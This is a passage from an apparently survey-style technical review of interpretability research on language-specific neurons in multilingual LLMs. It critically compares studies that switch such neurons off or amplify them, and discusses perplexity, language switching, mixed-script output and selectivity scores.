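$$a_j \leftarrow a_j+b_j .$$

In some runs they also switched off the neurons for the question's language, setting them to zero in Llama. The language classifier FastText then identified the language of each answer.

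In Llama, raising the desired language's neurons worked in 31 percent of cases with the smallest sets and 43 percent with the largest. Also zeroing the neurons of the question's language increased these rates to 42 and 55 percent. In the invented example, raising the Spanish neurons might cut the English lead from 5 logits to 2, so the model would still write English. Removing the 3 logits that the English neurons supply would then put Spanish ahead.

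The intervention worked much less well on Mistral-Nemo. Even with the largest sets and a replacement value of −2.5, the success rate rose only from 8.3 to 11.4 percent. A model that always answered in the language of the question would score 4.8 percent if the average includes pairs where the question was already in the desired language. Replacing activations with zero was only slightly less effective here than using −2.5, although it failed in the experiment with English questions.

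The researchers argue that adding to an activation disrupts a model less than replacing it. Llama's scores fit this, since replacing activations with the average for the desired language reached at most 43 percent, compared with 55 percent for adding. But in Mistral-Nemo, replacing did slightly better at every set size when the researchers also switched off the neurons for the question's language.

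### Losing a language, choosing another, losing coherence

When a model answers an English question in Spanish, the answer shows only that Spanish words had become more probable when it began to write. The model may still be able to write English. A model has lost a language if it can no longer write or predict it even when the context makes clear which language comes next. If it can still write and predict the language in such contexts but produces good text in a different one, it has switched languages. A model that produces gibberish or repeats itself endlessly, whatever language the prompt is in, has lost the ability to write coherently.

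Unmodified models also answer in the wrong language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, tested models in 15 languages and found that even the strongest sometimes failed to answer in the user's language, while Llama's chat models and Mistral's models often failed. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) fine-tuned models to answer factual questions in seven languages. The models shared what they had learned across languages but were biased in which language they answered in, so a model can have learned the answer and go wrong only in the language it uses. The final layers were crucial in determining that language.

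This bias usually favors English and other languages with plenty of training data. All the questions in the eight-language experiment were in English, so the switches to Russian or Thai went against the bias and are unlikely to be ordinary confusion. A switch from Italian to English would need a closer comparison with the unmodified model to rule out ordinary confusion.

Starting the answer in the target language and letting the model continue would help tell the failures apart, as would measuring NLL on real text. The expected results are as follows.

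| Failure | Free answer | Continuing a text in the target language | NLL in the target language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another language chosen | readable and relevant, in the wrong language | nearly normal | small rise, mostly where the language is still open | nearly normal |
| Language lost | broken, or in the wrong language | poor | large rise throughout | nearly normal |
| Coherence lost | gibberish or endless repetition | poor | large rise throughout | also poor |

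The last column matters because gibberish in one language doesn't prove general damage. A model that writes gibberish for Japanese prompts but answers English ones well may have lost only Japanese. Real cases can also be mixtures, such as the Hindi output, described in a later section, that turned into English while perplexity fell.

With its English neurons set to −1, Llama still gave some answers in English, which suggests that it could still write the language. The answers in other languages look more like a switch to another language than a loss of English, but the team did not grade them or measure NLL, so some may be incoherent.

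### Transfer neurons set to zero

Zeroing alone can also produce a readable answer in another language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports cases of this in LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, where the team zeroed 1,000 neurons at a time, about 0.2 percent of the total. They define a neuron's activation as the product $g_ju_j$ rather than the gate alone, but setting either to zero has the same effect.

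Much like Tang's and Zhao's teams, the researchers propose that the early layers move text into a region of the model's internal space that all languages share, and that the late layers move it back. To find neurons that do this, the team took the vector $h$ just before the feed-forward block and measured how much closer one neuron's contribution brought it to a chosen center $C$:

$$\mathrm{Score}_j=\mathrm{mean}\bigl[\cos(h+g_ju_jw_j,\,C)-\cos(h,\,C)\bigr].$$

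The mean covers 1,000 sentences in the language. Type-1 neurons come from layers 1 to 20 and move the vector towards the average of English and target-language sentences with the same meanings. Type-2 neurons come from layers 21 to 32 and move it towards the average of the target-language sentences alone. The team selected the top 1,000 of each type for Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

Only type 2 neurons have much to do with a particular language. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in a neuron's activation depends on whether the text is in the target language. In LLaMA3-8B, this share averages 16 to 25 percent for type 2, depending on the language. For type 1, it is 16 percent in Japanese but only 3 to 5 percent in the other three languages.

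The researchers tested free generation by giving the models open-ended writing prompts, such as one about a day when gravity reverses. They read 50 answers per language for each intervention and compared them with the unmodified models' answers. They relied on machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian, in which they are not proficient.

| Model | Type-1 neurons at zero | Type-2 neurons at zero |
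|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | gibberish in all four languages | gibberish in many answers, coherent text in another language in some |
| Mistral-7B | less fluent: repetitive Italian, short and fragmented Dutch, mild repetition in Japanese and Korean | moderately less fluent, with an occasional switch such as Italian to English |
| Aya Expanse 8B | mostly coherent, with less varied sentences | much repetition; some answers in another language or a mixture of two |

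The researchers also compared each language's average internal vector with and without that language's neurons, and repeated this with the neurons selected for other languages. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over the four languages. A value of 1 means the vector's direction did not change, and 0 means the new direction is unrelated to the old one.

| Model | Type 1, same language | Type 1, other languages | Type 2, same language | Type 2, other languages |
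|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Zeroing type-1 neurons in LLaMA3-8B sends the average vector in an unrelated direction, whichever language the team selected them for. Judging by the paper's overlap index, Dutch and Italian share about 860 of their 1,000 type-1 neurons, and even Japanese and Dutch share about 560. The gibberish is therefore probably a loss of coherence that has little to do with Japanese or Dutch in particular. In Mistral and Aya, the vectors change much less and the text stays much more readable.

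Type-2 neurons are more selective. In every model, a language's own set changes its vector more than other languages' sets do. The researchers' claim that type-2 neurons have "little to no influence" on other languages is fair for Mistral and Aya, but in LLaMA3-8B a similarity of 0.69 is a considerable change.

The random controls cover short answers and internal vectors, but not the open-ended texts. The short-answer test uses only factual questions from the MKQA collection that LLaMA3-8B had originally answered fairly well. The score, F1, measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. Because the selected questions had high initial scores, almost any change to the model is likely to lower those scores, so the comparison with random neurons from the same layers is essential.

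| Neurons at zero, LLaMA3-8B | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (F1) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Type 1 (change) | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Random (change) | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The type-1 neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but Japanese and Korean unexpectedly lose the least. They start furthest from the shared region, so they should depend most on the neurons that carry them there. Korean keeps about 90% of its score, even though the same intervention turned open-ended Korean answers into gibberish. This may be because factual answers are only a few words long, so errors can't build up much.

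When zeroing type-2 neurons made the model switch languages, it tended to switch to a related or nearby one, from Italian to English or from Japanese to Chinese, and its answers still fitted the question. This suggests that the model had already processed the prompt's meaning and determined the answer's content before the choice of language went wrong. These switches came from only removing the neurons' contribution, whereas those at −1 also involved a push in the opposite direction.

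Several differences could explain why setting neurons to zero was enough here but not for English in *Language Arithmetics*. The team zeroed 1,000 neurons instead of at most 151, and selected them by how far they move the internal vector rather than by LAPE. The prompts were also in languages other than English, and a model that already favours English needs less disruption to switch from Italian to English than from English to Russian.

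## Hindi in Llama-3.2: lower perplexity after the language is lost

Nobody measured perplexity when fixing English neurons at −1 pushed Llama into Spanish or Russian. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a related intervention on Hindi. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, perplexity fell by more than two thirds, even though the team found that many of the model's continuations of Hindi text had turned into fluent English. A fall in perplexity would normally mean that the model had become better at Hindi.

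### Sorting neurons by script and word order

The team tested whether language neurons respond to a language or to its script. They ran LAPE on FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages, with essentially the same settings as Tang and colleagues. Then they converted the sentences in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters with a standard transliteration program and ran LAPE again. The "overlap" set contains the neurons that LAPE selected for Hindi both times, and the "only-native" set contains those it selected only when the Hindi text was in Devanagari, its usual script.

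Few neurons are selected for both native-script and romanized text. The team measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. It averages about 0.11 across languages in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the two selections are equally large, 0.11 means that only about a fifth of the native-script neurons are also selected for romanized text.

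English also has an only-native set, even though its text was identical in both runs, so those neurons must have dropped out because the text in the other languages changed. A neuron that fires on Latin letters may appear specific to English when Hindi and Russian are written in their own scripts, but not when every text is in Latin letters.

In a second comparison, the team shuffled the words within each sentence. The paper also uses "overlap" for neurons that LAPE selects for both ordinary and shuffled text, so "script-overlap" and "order-overlap" are clearer names for the overlap sets from the two comparisons. LAPE selects "only-unshuffled" neurons for ordinary text but not for shuffled text. The similarity between the ordinary and shuffled selections is about 0.60, so the order-overlap set contains roughly three quarters of a language's usual LAPE neurons. This is unsurprising, since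 LAPE counts how often a neuron fires on individual tokens and shuffling keeps most of the tokens.

### The changes in perplexity

The team set the neurons from the shuffling comparison to zero. For the romanization sets, they replaced the Hindi neurons' activations with their mean values on English text while the model processed Hindi, and the English neurons' activations with their mean values on Hindi text while it processed English. They changed the neurons in all layers at once and used the first 100 FLORES+ examples in each language. The table gives perplexity after the intervention divided by perplexity before it, so 1 means no change.

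| Neurons and replacement | Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | Llama-3.2-1B, English | Llama-3-8B, Hindi | Llama-3-8B, English | Gemma-2-2B, Hindi | Gemma-2-2B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only-native, other language's mean | 0.31 | 1.50 | 7.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 5.21 |
| Script-overlap, other language's mean | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| Order-overlap, zero | 2.79 | 1.12 | 4.35 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 3.05 |
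| Only-unshuffled, zero | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Zeroing the order-overlap set comes closest to the original LAPE experiment. In the two Llama models, zeroing the Hindi set raises the loss on Hindi by about 1.0 and 1.5 nats, and zeroing the English set has little effect on English. The tables give each set's effect only on its own language, so they don't show how much zeroing it damages other languages.

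For each set, the team also changed an equal number of neurons drawn at random from the whole model. In the Llama models, these controls never moved perplexity by more than 6 percent. In Gemma, one random set cut Chinese perplexity by 85 percent and another more than tripled it. In paired t-tests over the 100 examples, the chosen and random neurons differed significantly in nearly every case. But these tests treat the examples as the sample, so they show only that a chosen set differs from the random set it was compared with, and in Gemma another random draw could reverse the result.

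Hindi perplexity in Llama-3.2-1B fell far more than chance would explain. The perplexity ratio was 0.31 with the only-native neurons switched off and 0.97 in the random control, with a p-value of about $10^{-38}$. However, the t-test cannot show whether the model improved.

### Which text did the team score?

Verma and colleagues attribute the drop in perplexity to the model switching to English, to which it assigns higher probability. This explanation works only if they computed perplexity on the model's own continuations, but they never state which text they scored. The method section mentions "perplexity on FLORES+ dev examples", which suggests fixed Hindi sentences, while the explanation in the appendix refers to generated text.

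An invented example shows why this matters. A model continues a Hindi prompt with eight tokens, and the tester scores them with the same model. Normally it writes eight Hindi tokens and gives each a probability of 0.25. After the intervention it writes eight English tokens, the first with a probability of 0.2 and the others with 0.6. The average loss is then

$$\frac{-\ln 0.2-7\ln 0.6}{8}\approx 0.65 ,$$

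which is a perplexity of 1.9. If the tester instead scores eight tokens of a real Hindi sentence, their probability might drop from 0.2 to 0.02 each.

| Scored text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own continuation | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| A fixed Hindi sentence | 5.0 | 50 | 10 |

The continuation has lower perplexity even though it contains no Hindi. The fixed sentence is in Hindi regardless of what the model would write, so its perplexity shows the damage.

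The starting perplexities are too high for either text the team might have used. Replacing the only-native neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised English perplexity by 1,177, to 1.498 times its starting value, so it must have started at about $1177/0.498\approx 2360$. The other English results for this model give nearly the same figure. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports perplexities between 22 and 148 for a BLOOM model of similar size on FLORES text in ten languages. A model's own continuation should usually have even lower perplexity, because it consists of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. A few extreme examples may have inflated the averages, or the calculation may contain an error.

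For Hindi, the same calculation gives a perplexity of about 2,600. This is even stranger, because Llama-3's tokenizer splits Devanagari into byte-level pieces (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026, *The Latin Substrate*). After the first piece of a character, the rest is often easy to predict, which should keep perplexity per token low. For Assamese, another Indian language that Llama's tokenizer splits into very small pieces, *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026) reports a perplexity of only 2.8 for Llama-3.2-3B.

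The larger Llama model makes the switching explanation harder to judge. In that model, the same replacement of only-native neurons multiplied Hindi perplexity by 7.7. Verma's team attributes this rise to switching as well, into languages such as Bengali. If they scored fixed Hindi text, switching isn't needed to explain the rise, since the model became worse at predicting Hindi. The fall in the small model would then need explaining, though it would not be impossible. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports that amplifying French neurons lowered perplexity on English in Gemma 2 9B.

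Even on generated text, a switch to English would not necessarily lower perplexity. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that on XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in many languages, Hindi had the lowest perplexity of the languages compared and English had the highest. Tokenization can produce differences of this kind. The model AssameseLM-E2B has a perplexity of 146 on the text where Llama has 2.8, because it uses about a fifth as many tokens. Bits per byte removes this effect when two models score the same text, and on that measure they are almost equal (0.749 and 0.742). It doesn't solve the problem here, because the text itself changes.

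Repetition can also lower the perplexity of generated text. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports lower perplexity after repeating a passage two, three or four times. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), the researchers used a separate model to score text written under interventions, and perplexity did not match their ratings of coherence. They suspect this was because of repetitive outputs.

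The English continuations are therefore good evidence that the model stopped writing Hindi. It remains unproven whether they caused the fall in perplexity and whether the model lost its underlying ability in Hindi. Scoring the same Hindi sentences before and after the intervention, separately from the continuations, would answer both questions.

### Two scripts in one word

Zeroing the order-overlap neurons produced a different failure. In one output, Llama-3.2-1B wrote the Hindi word for "tenants" as किरायedarों, with the beginning and plural ending in Devanagari and the middle in Latin letters. The letters still spell the right sounds, so the model evidently chose the correct Hindi word but wrote part of it in the wrong script.

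Another output began to repeat a prompt about Vidal, a 28-year-old footballer. The model wrote part of the word for "-year-old" in Bengali letters and Vidal's name in Latin letters, then continued in English. Some outputs were in English from the first word. Gemma-2-2B also mixed scripts within words. In Chinese, for example, it wrote "Stanford" as two Chinese characters followed by "ford".

Verma's team reports that the model mixed scripts within a word only when the order-overlap neurons were set to zero. When random or only-unshuffled neurons were set to zero, any change of script came between words. The team prints nine Hindi examples from Llama-3.2-1B but doesn't report how often the failure occurred, so it is unclear how common it is.

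A word can change script halfway because the model writes it in several tokens. The Latin letters may come from the model's middle layers. Saji, Husain and colleagues found in *RomanLens* that these layers often represent a word in romanized form before the native script appears. If the zeroed neurons help convert the romanized form to native script, parts of it could reach the output. Nobody has tested this explanation on the mixed words.

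### Measures that would catch these errors

Marchisio and colleagues run an automatic language detector on each line of an answer, and the answer passes only if every line is in the right language. For languages not written in Latin script, they then check the answers that passed for English words. If 40 of 100 Hindi answers contain a line in another language, the line-level pass rate is 60 percent. If 15 of the remaining 60 contain an English word, the word-level pass rate is 75 percent.

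A line detector may still label a sentence as Hindi when only one word contains Latin letters. A program can find such words by checking each character's Unicode range, the block of codes reserved for its script. It should look for words that mix two scripts, since a correct Hindi sentence may contain an abbreviation in Latin letters, such as HIV. The table shows what we could expect each measure to detect.

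| Error in a Hindi answer | Language detector | Script check | Loss on fixed Hindi text | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English throughout | yes | yes | only if prediction of Hindi also suffers | yes |
| Latin letters inside Hindi words | often missed | yes | perhaps a small rise | yes |
| Marathi, also in Devanagari | usually | no | only if prediction of Hindi also suffers | yes |
| Endless repetition in Hindi | no | no | may be missed | yes |
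| Fluent Hindi that ignores the prompt | no | no | may be missed | yes |

Task scores can also miss a switch to another language. MGSM, for example, scores only the final number. To detect repetition, *RangeSWA* (2026) measures the variety of words in a text and the share of repeated four-word sequences, in addition to perplexity. These two checks take little compute, but neither measures whether an answer makes sense.

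### Script or language?

Verma's team concludes that language neurons mainly encode script. The small overlap between the neurons for native-script and romanized Hindi supports this, as does the correct Hindi word with Latin letters in the middle. But LAPE's cutoffs may exaggerate the separation. For example, a neuron that fires on 55 percent of Devanagari tokens and 50 percent of romanized Hindi tokens would count as native-only if the cutoff were between those values.

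Llama-3.2-1B also handles romanized Hindi less well than Devanagari. Its English translations scored 0.58 for similarity to a reference translation when the source was in Devanagari, but only 0.14 when it was romanized. Some neurons may be missing from the romanized selection because the model hardly recognizes the text as Hindi. This cannot fully explain the low overlap, because the team reports that overlap is also low for Russian in Llama-3-8B, which translates romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic (0.67 against 0.75).

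Models do share a good deal between scripts. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters in five Gemma models, using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many separate features, few of them active at once. The same sentence in the two scripts had a feature similarity of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts and 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. The gap between 0.58 and 0.28 suggests that many features depend on meaning, and the gap between 0.28 and 0.19 suggests that some may depend on the language regardless of script. Karne counted all active features rather than those selected for a language, so the result is compatible with language neurons that are specific to one script.

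The paper draws conflicting conclusions about which neurons matter most. The main text emphasizes neurons that persist when the script or word order changes, while the appendix emphasizes those tied to script. In Llama, the romanization results fit the appendix better, since replacing the script-overlap neurons changes perplexity by no more than about 6 percent. But that set is probably much smaller than the only-native set, which could explain some of the difference.

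If the only-native neurons carried nothing but script, we might expect giving them English values to produce Hindi in Latin letters. Gurgurov and colleagues showed that a model can write this way by adding a vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which turned its Devanagari answers into romanized Hindi while largely preserving their meaning. They also changed all 70 test answers from Latin letters to Devanagari by replacing the outputs of five attention heads, at every step, with outputs from a run on Devanagari text. Doing the same with five random heads changed none of the answers.

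Verma's team instead got fluent English, so the only-native neurons may also influence the choice of language. However, the replacement values were the neurons' means over English text, which reflect both the Latin alphabet and the English language. Using means over romanized Hindi would change the script without introducing English. If the model still wrote English, either the neurons do more than select an alphabet or this model defaults to English when writing in Latin letters. Repeating the test with romanized Russian in Llama-3-8B would help to separate these explanations, because that model handles romanized Russian well.

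## Whether the damage is selective on tasks and under statistical tests

Verma's team switched off each language's neurons and reported the damage only to that language. Three other studies from 2026 measure the damage to other languages too. Their results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the neurons, because a neuron can fire strongly for a language even if switching it off does little damage to that language.

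### Firing for a language and being needed for it

Suppose that on French text neuron X has an activation of 3 and neuron Y an activation of 0.2. A method that ranks neurons by how strongly they fire picks X. Now suppose that a small change in X's activation changes the loss (NLL) by only 0.01 times that amount, perhaps because X has small output weights or because a later layer cancels its contribution, while for Y the factor is 0.5. This factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the neuron were set to zero, which is 0.03 nats for X and 0.10 nats for Y. A method that ranks neurons by this estimate picks Y.

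The estimate is reliable only for small changes to one neuron at a time. If two neurons do the same job, the model may still work when one of them is switched off but fail when both are. Researchers therefore still have to switch off the whole set and measure the result.

### How CRANE selects neurons

In *CRANE*, Le and Li look for neurons that the model needs, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the output's score among the units that contributed to it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Each neuron gets a relevance value for every token, and adding these up over a text gives the neuron one value for that text.

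Le and Li don't simply select the neurons with the most relevance. They take a neuron's relevance values $R$ over many texts in one language and compute the kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-\mu)^4\bigr]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away. After normalizing it within each layer, they look for neurons that score high for the target language and low for the others.

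This rule fits the aim poorly, because kurtosis ignores how large the relevance is. A neuron whose relevance is 5 on half of all Vietnamese texts and 6 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1. One whose relevance is 0.01 on one text in a hundred and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, although it hardly ever matters. Le and Li treat the selected neurons as candidates and use the intervention to determine which sets the model depends on.

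### The LangSpec-F1 score

Their test sets the chosen neurons to zero and combines the losses in a score called LangSpec-F1. Let $S_\ell$ be the normal score in the target language $\ell$ and $\Delta_\ell$ the drop after the intervention, with any improvement counted as zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$P=\frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell+\max_{m\neq\ell}\Delta_m},\qquad R=\frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

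$P$ compares the target's drop with the largest drop in any other language, and $R$ is the share of the target's score that is lost. Using the largest drop avoids hiding harm to one language in an average. But the score $F$ mixes selectivity with the size of the loss. If an intervention lowers every language from 0.40 to 0.24, $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 0.4 and $F$ is 0.44, even though the damage is not selective. If it lowers only the target, from 0.40 to 0.39, the damage is entirely selective but $F$ is about 0.05.

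### Results on understanding tests

The main experiment uses the 7-billion-parameter base version of LLaMA-2. The test is MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese, and the Vietnamese part of Belebele for Vietnamese. MMLU and C-Eval are collections of exam questions. The table gives normal accuracy in percent, then the change in percentage points. Le and Li say that all three methods switched off the same number of neurons, but don't say how many.

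| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | −0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | −11.0 | −6.7 | −9.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | −10.6 | −6.5 | −14.9 | 0.475 |
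| Random, English control | −3.3 | −2.9 | −0.4 | 0.127 |
| Random, Chinese control | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese control | −0.9 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.060 |

Switching off CRANE's English or Vietnamese neurons does far more damage than switching off random ones, but much of the damage falls on the other languages. The Vietnamese set has the best score in the table, 0.475, but it would still have scored 0.44 if the other languages had dropped as much as Vietnamese did. The Chinese set harms Chinese less than it harms the other two languages, and it scores below its random control. This contradicts the paper's claim that CRANE does better than the other methods in every setting.

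All three tests offer four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Switching off the Vietnamese set removes all of the model's margin above chance in Vietnamese, about two thirds of it in Chinese and half in English, which still looks moderately selective. Switching off the English set removes 53 percent of the margin in English, 69 percent in Chinese and 75 percent in Vietnamese, so by this measure it harms English the least. The comparison is rough because the tests also differ in subject and difficulty. Using Belebele, which has parallel versions in many languages, for all three languages would have removed that problem.

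### Results on free answers

For free generation, Le and Li followed Tang and colleagues' procedure and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 10. The table again gives the normal score, followed by the changes.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (grade) | 3.23 | 2.37 | 1.93 | |
| LAPE, English | −0.19 | −0.09 | +0.09 | 0.106 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.23 | +0.30 | +0.24 | 0.000 |
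| LAPE, Vietnamese | +0.10 | −0.13 | +0.33 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | −1.59 | −1.13 | −0.40 | 0.534 |
| CRANE, Chinese | −0.66 | −0.90 | −0.34 | 0.458 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | −1.10 | −0.67 | −0.21 | 0.132 |
| Random, English control | −1.13 | −0.64 | −0.06 | 0.441 |
| Random, Chinese control | −0.64 | −0.21 | +0.09 | 0.142 |
| Random, Vietnamese control | −0.50 | −0.94 | −0.07 | 0.075 |

Switching off CRANE's English set does the most damage in every column, including Chinese and Vietnamese. Switching off the Vietnamese set lowers the English grade five times as much as the Vietnamese grade, but the Vietnamese grade starts less than a point above the bottom of the scale, so it has little room to fall. Switching off random neurons gives a score of 0.441 for English, not far below CRANE's 0.534, so general damage can easily produce a high score.

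The clearest selective loss appears when Le and Li take the neuron sets found in the base model and switch them off in LLaMA-2-Chat, the version trained for conversation. Switching off the Vietnamese set lowers Vietnamese accuracy from 40.7 to 28.7 percent, while English falls by 2.9 points and Chinese by 2.2. Grades for free answers drop from 7.0 to 4.9 in Vietnamese and from 6.8 to 5.5 in Chinese, and barely change in English. Switching off the English set lowers the Vietnamese grade more than the English one, by 3.8 points compared with 2.0. The paper reports no random controls for the chat model, so it isn't clear how much of the Vietnamese loss would have come from switching off a random set of the same size.

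### Why LAPE's neurons did so little

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) cites *CRANE* for the claim that LAPE's neurons score near zero on LangSpec-F1. *CRANE*'s tables mostly support this. Of LAPE's twelve scores across both models and both kinds of test, eleven are at most 0.034. The exception is English generation in the base model, at 0.106.

This seems to conflict with the rise in perplexity that Tang's team found after zeroing LAPE neurons. The choice of model cannot explain the difference, because Tang's team compared selection methods on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Both teams also used zero as the replacement value and tested English, Chinese and Vietnamese. The remaining explanations are the measure, the number of neurons, and possibly the languages that LAPE compared, since Le and Li studied three languages and Tang's team studied seven.

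The choice of measure probably explains much of the gap on the understanding tests. In the overlap study, replacing Llama-3.1-8B's Vietnamese LAPE neurons with foreign means multiplied perplexity by 2.5 but lowered the Belebele score by only 4.6 points. The neurons, model and intervention were the same for both results, so only the measure can explain the difference.

The results for free answers are harder to reconcile. On almost the same questions, zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese grade by 1.84 points in Tang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model but raised it by 0.30 in Le and Li's smaller one. The smaller model's low starting grades leave less room for a loss, but they don't explain a rise. The studies also used different judges, GPT-4 in the first and GPT-4o in the second. No experiment varies only one of these factors, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

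The number of neurons switched off may matter most, but nobody can check this without the counts. Switching off random neurons damages Tang's model by at most 0.17 points in any language, whereas Le and Li's random English control does 1.13 points of damage in English. Le and Li's sets may therefore cover a much larger share of the network, although a smaller model may also be more fragile. But switching off LAPE's English neurons lowers the English exam score by only 0.03 points, while switching off a random set of supposedly the same size lowers it by 3.3. LAPE may have selected neurons that matter unusually little, or its sets may have been smaller than the others. Measuring NLL with the same masks would show whether they reproduce the damage Tang's team saw.

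### A set chosen by firing that does destroy Chinese

LAPE's poor scores in *CRANE* do not mean that every firing-based method fails. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by activation and got one of the largest losses in this literature. They averaged the size of each neuron's product $g_ju_j$, ignoring its sign, over text in English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. If $M_{d,j}$ is the average for domain $d$, the neuron's share for that domain is

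$$\sigma_{d,j}=\frac{M_{d,j}}{\sum_{d'}M_{d',j}} .$$

A neuron that is equally active in every domain has a share of 0.25 for each. The 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest overall activity were excluded, because removing them would harm everything. The 2 percent with the highest share for one domain were then set to zero. The reported loss is the resulting rise in NLL minus the rise from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

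In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese set raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, and by 0.013 nats on English. Zeroing a quarter as many neurons (2,293) raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. Averaged over the four domains, the loss on the target rose by 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B, and the average change elsewhere was close to zero in all three models.

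Some of the separation may reflect the type of document rather than the language, because the English text is from Wikipedia, while the Spanish and Chinese text is from OPUS-100, a collection of translated sentences. This difference can hardly explain the loss of 8.58 nats, though, since the Spanish and Chinese neuron sets barely overlap even though the text for both languages came from the same collection.

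The same study gives a reason for caution about relying on perplexity. Armstrong and colleagues also gave the models 150 English arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection. Llama-3.2-3B solved 29.3 percent with either random neurons or its Spanish neurons set to zero, but only 19.3 percent with its Chinese neurons set to zero. Measured by NLL, zeroing the Chinese neurons had seemed harmless outside their own domain. The ten-point drop amounts to only 15 problems, about twice the standard error if the two runs are treated as independent, and neither of the other models shows a similar loss. The researchers suspect that Llama saw more mathematics in Chinese during training, but they have no data on this.

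### An audit of 17 models

These tables have no error ranges. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) includes them for a test of Chinese and English in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Language neurons are one of four topics in the paper, which is about whether reported similarities between language models and brains hold under stricter controls.

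They score each neuron by the product of activation and gradient described above,

$$A_j=\mathrm{mean}\left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial a_j}\right| ,$$

and use these scores to find the neurons that are selective for each language. They then set the top neurons to zero, varying the share from 0.05 to 1 percent, and compare the result with equally many random neurons. The text consists of 44 matched sentences in each language. The researchers chose the neurons on 32 of them and measured the loss on the other 12.

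Chinese selectivity is the loss on Chinese minus the loss on English when the Chinese neurons are off. English selectivity swaps the two languages. To calculate an interval for each value, Wu and colleagues draw 12 sentences at random from the 12 test sentences, allowing repeats, and recalculate the value, repeating this 3,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results, and the selectivity counts as significant if the whole interval is above zero.

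By this standard, Chinese selectivity is significant in all 17 models, and English selectivity is significant in only five. In the other 12, the English interval includes zero. The table shows seven of the models, and the sums in its last column are calculated from the first two columns.

| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | English significant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.3 | 0.7 | yes | 4.0 |
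| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 0.1 | no | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | yes | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | no | 9.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.5 | −1.0 | no | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.1 | 0.3 | yes | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | no | 4.6 |

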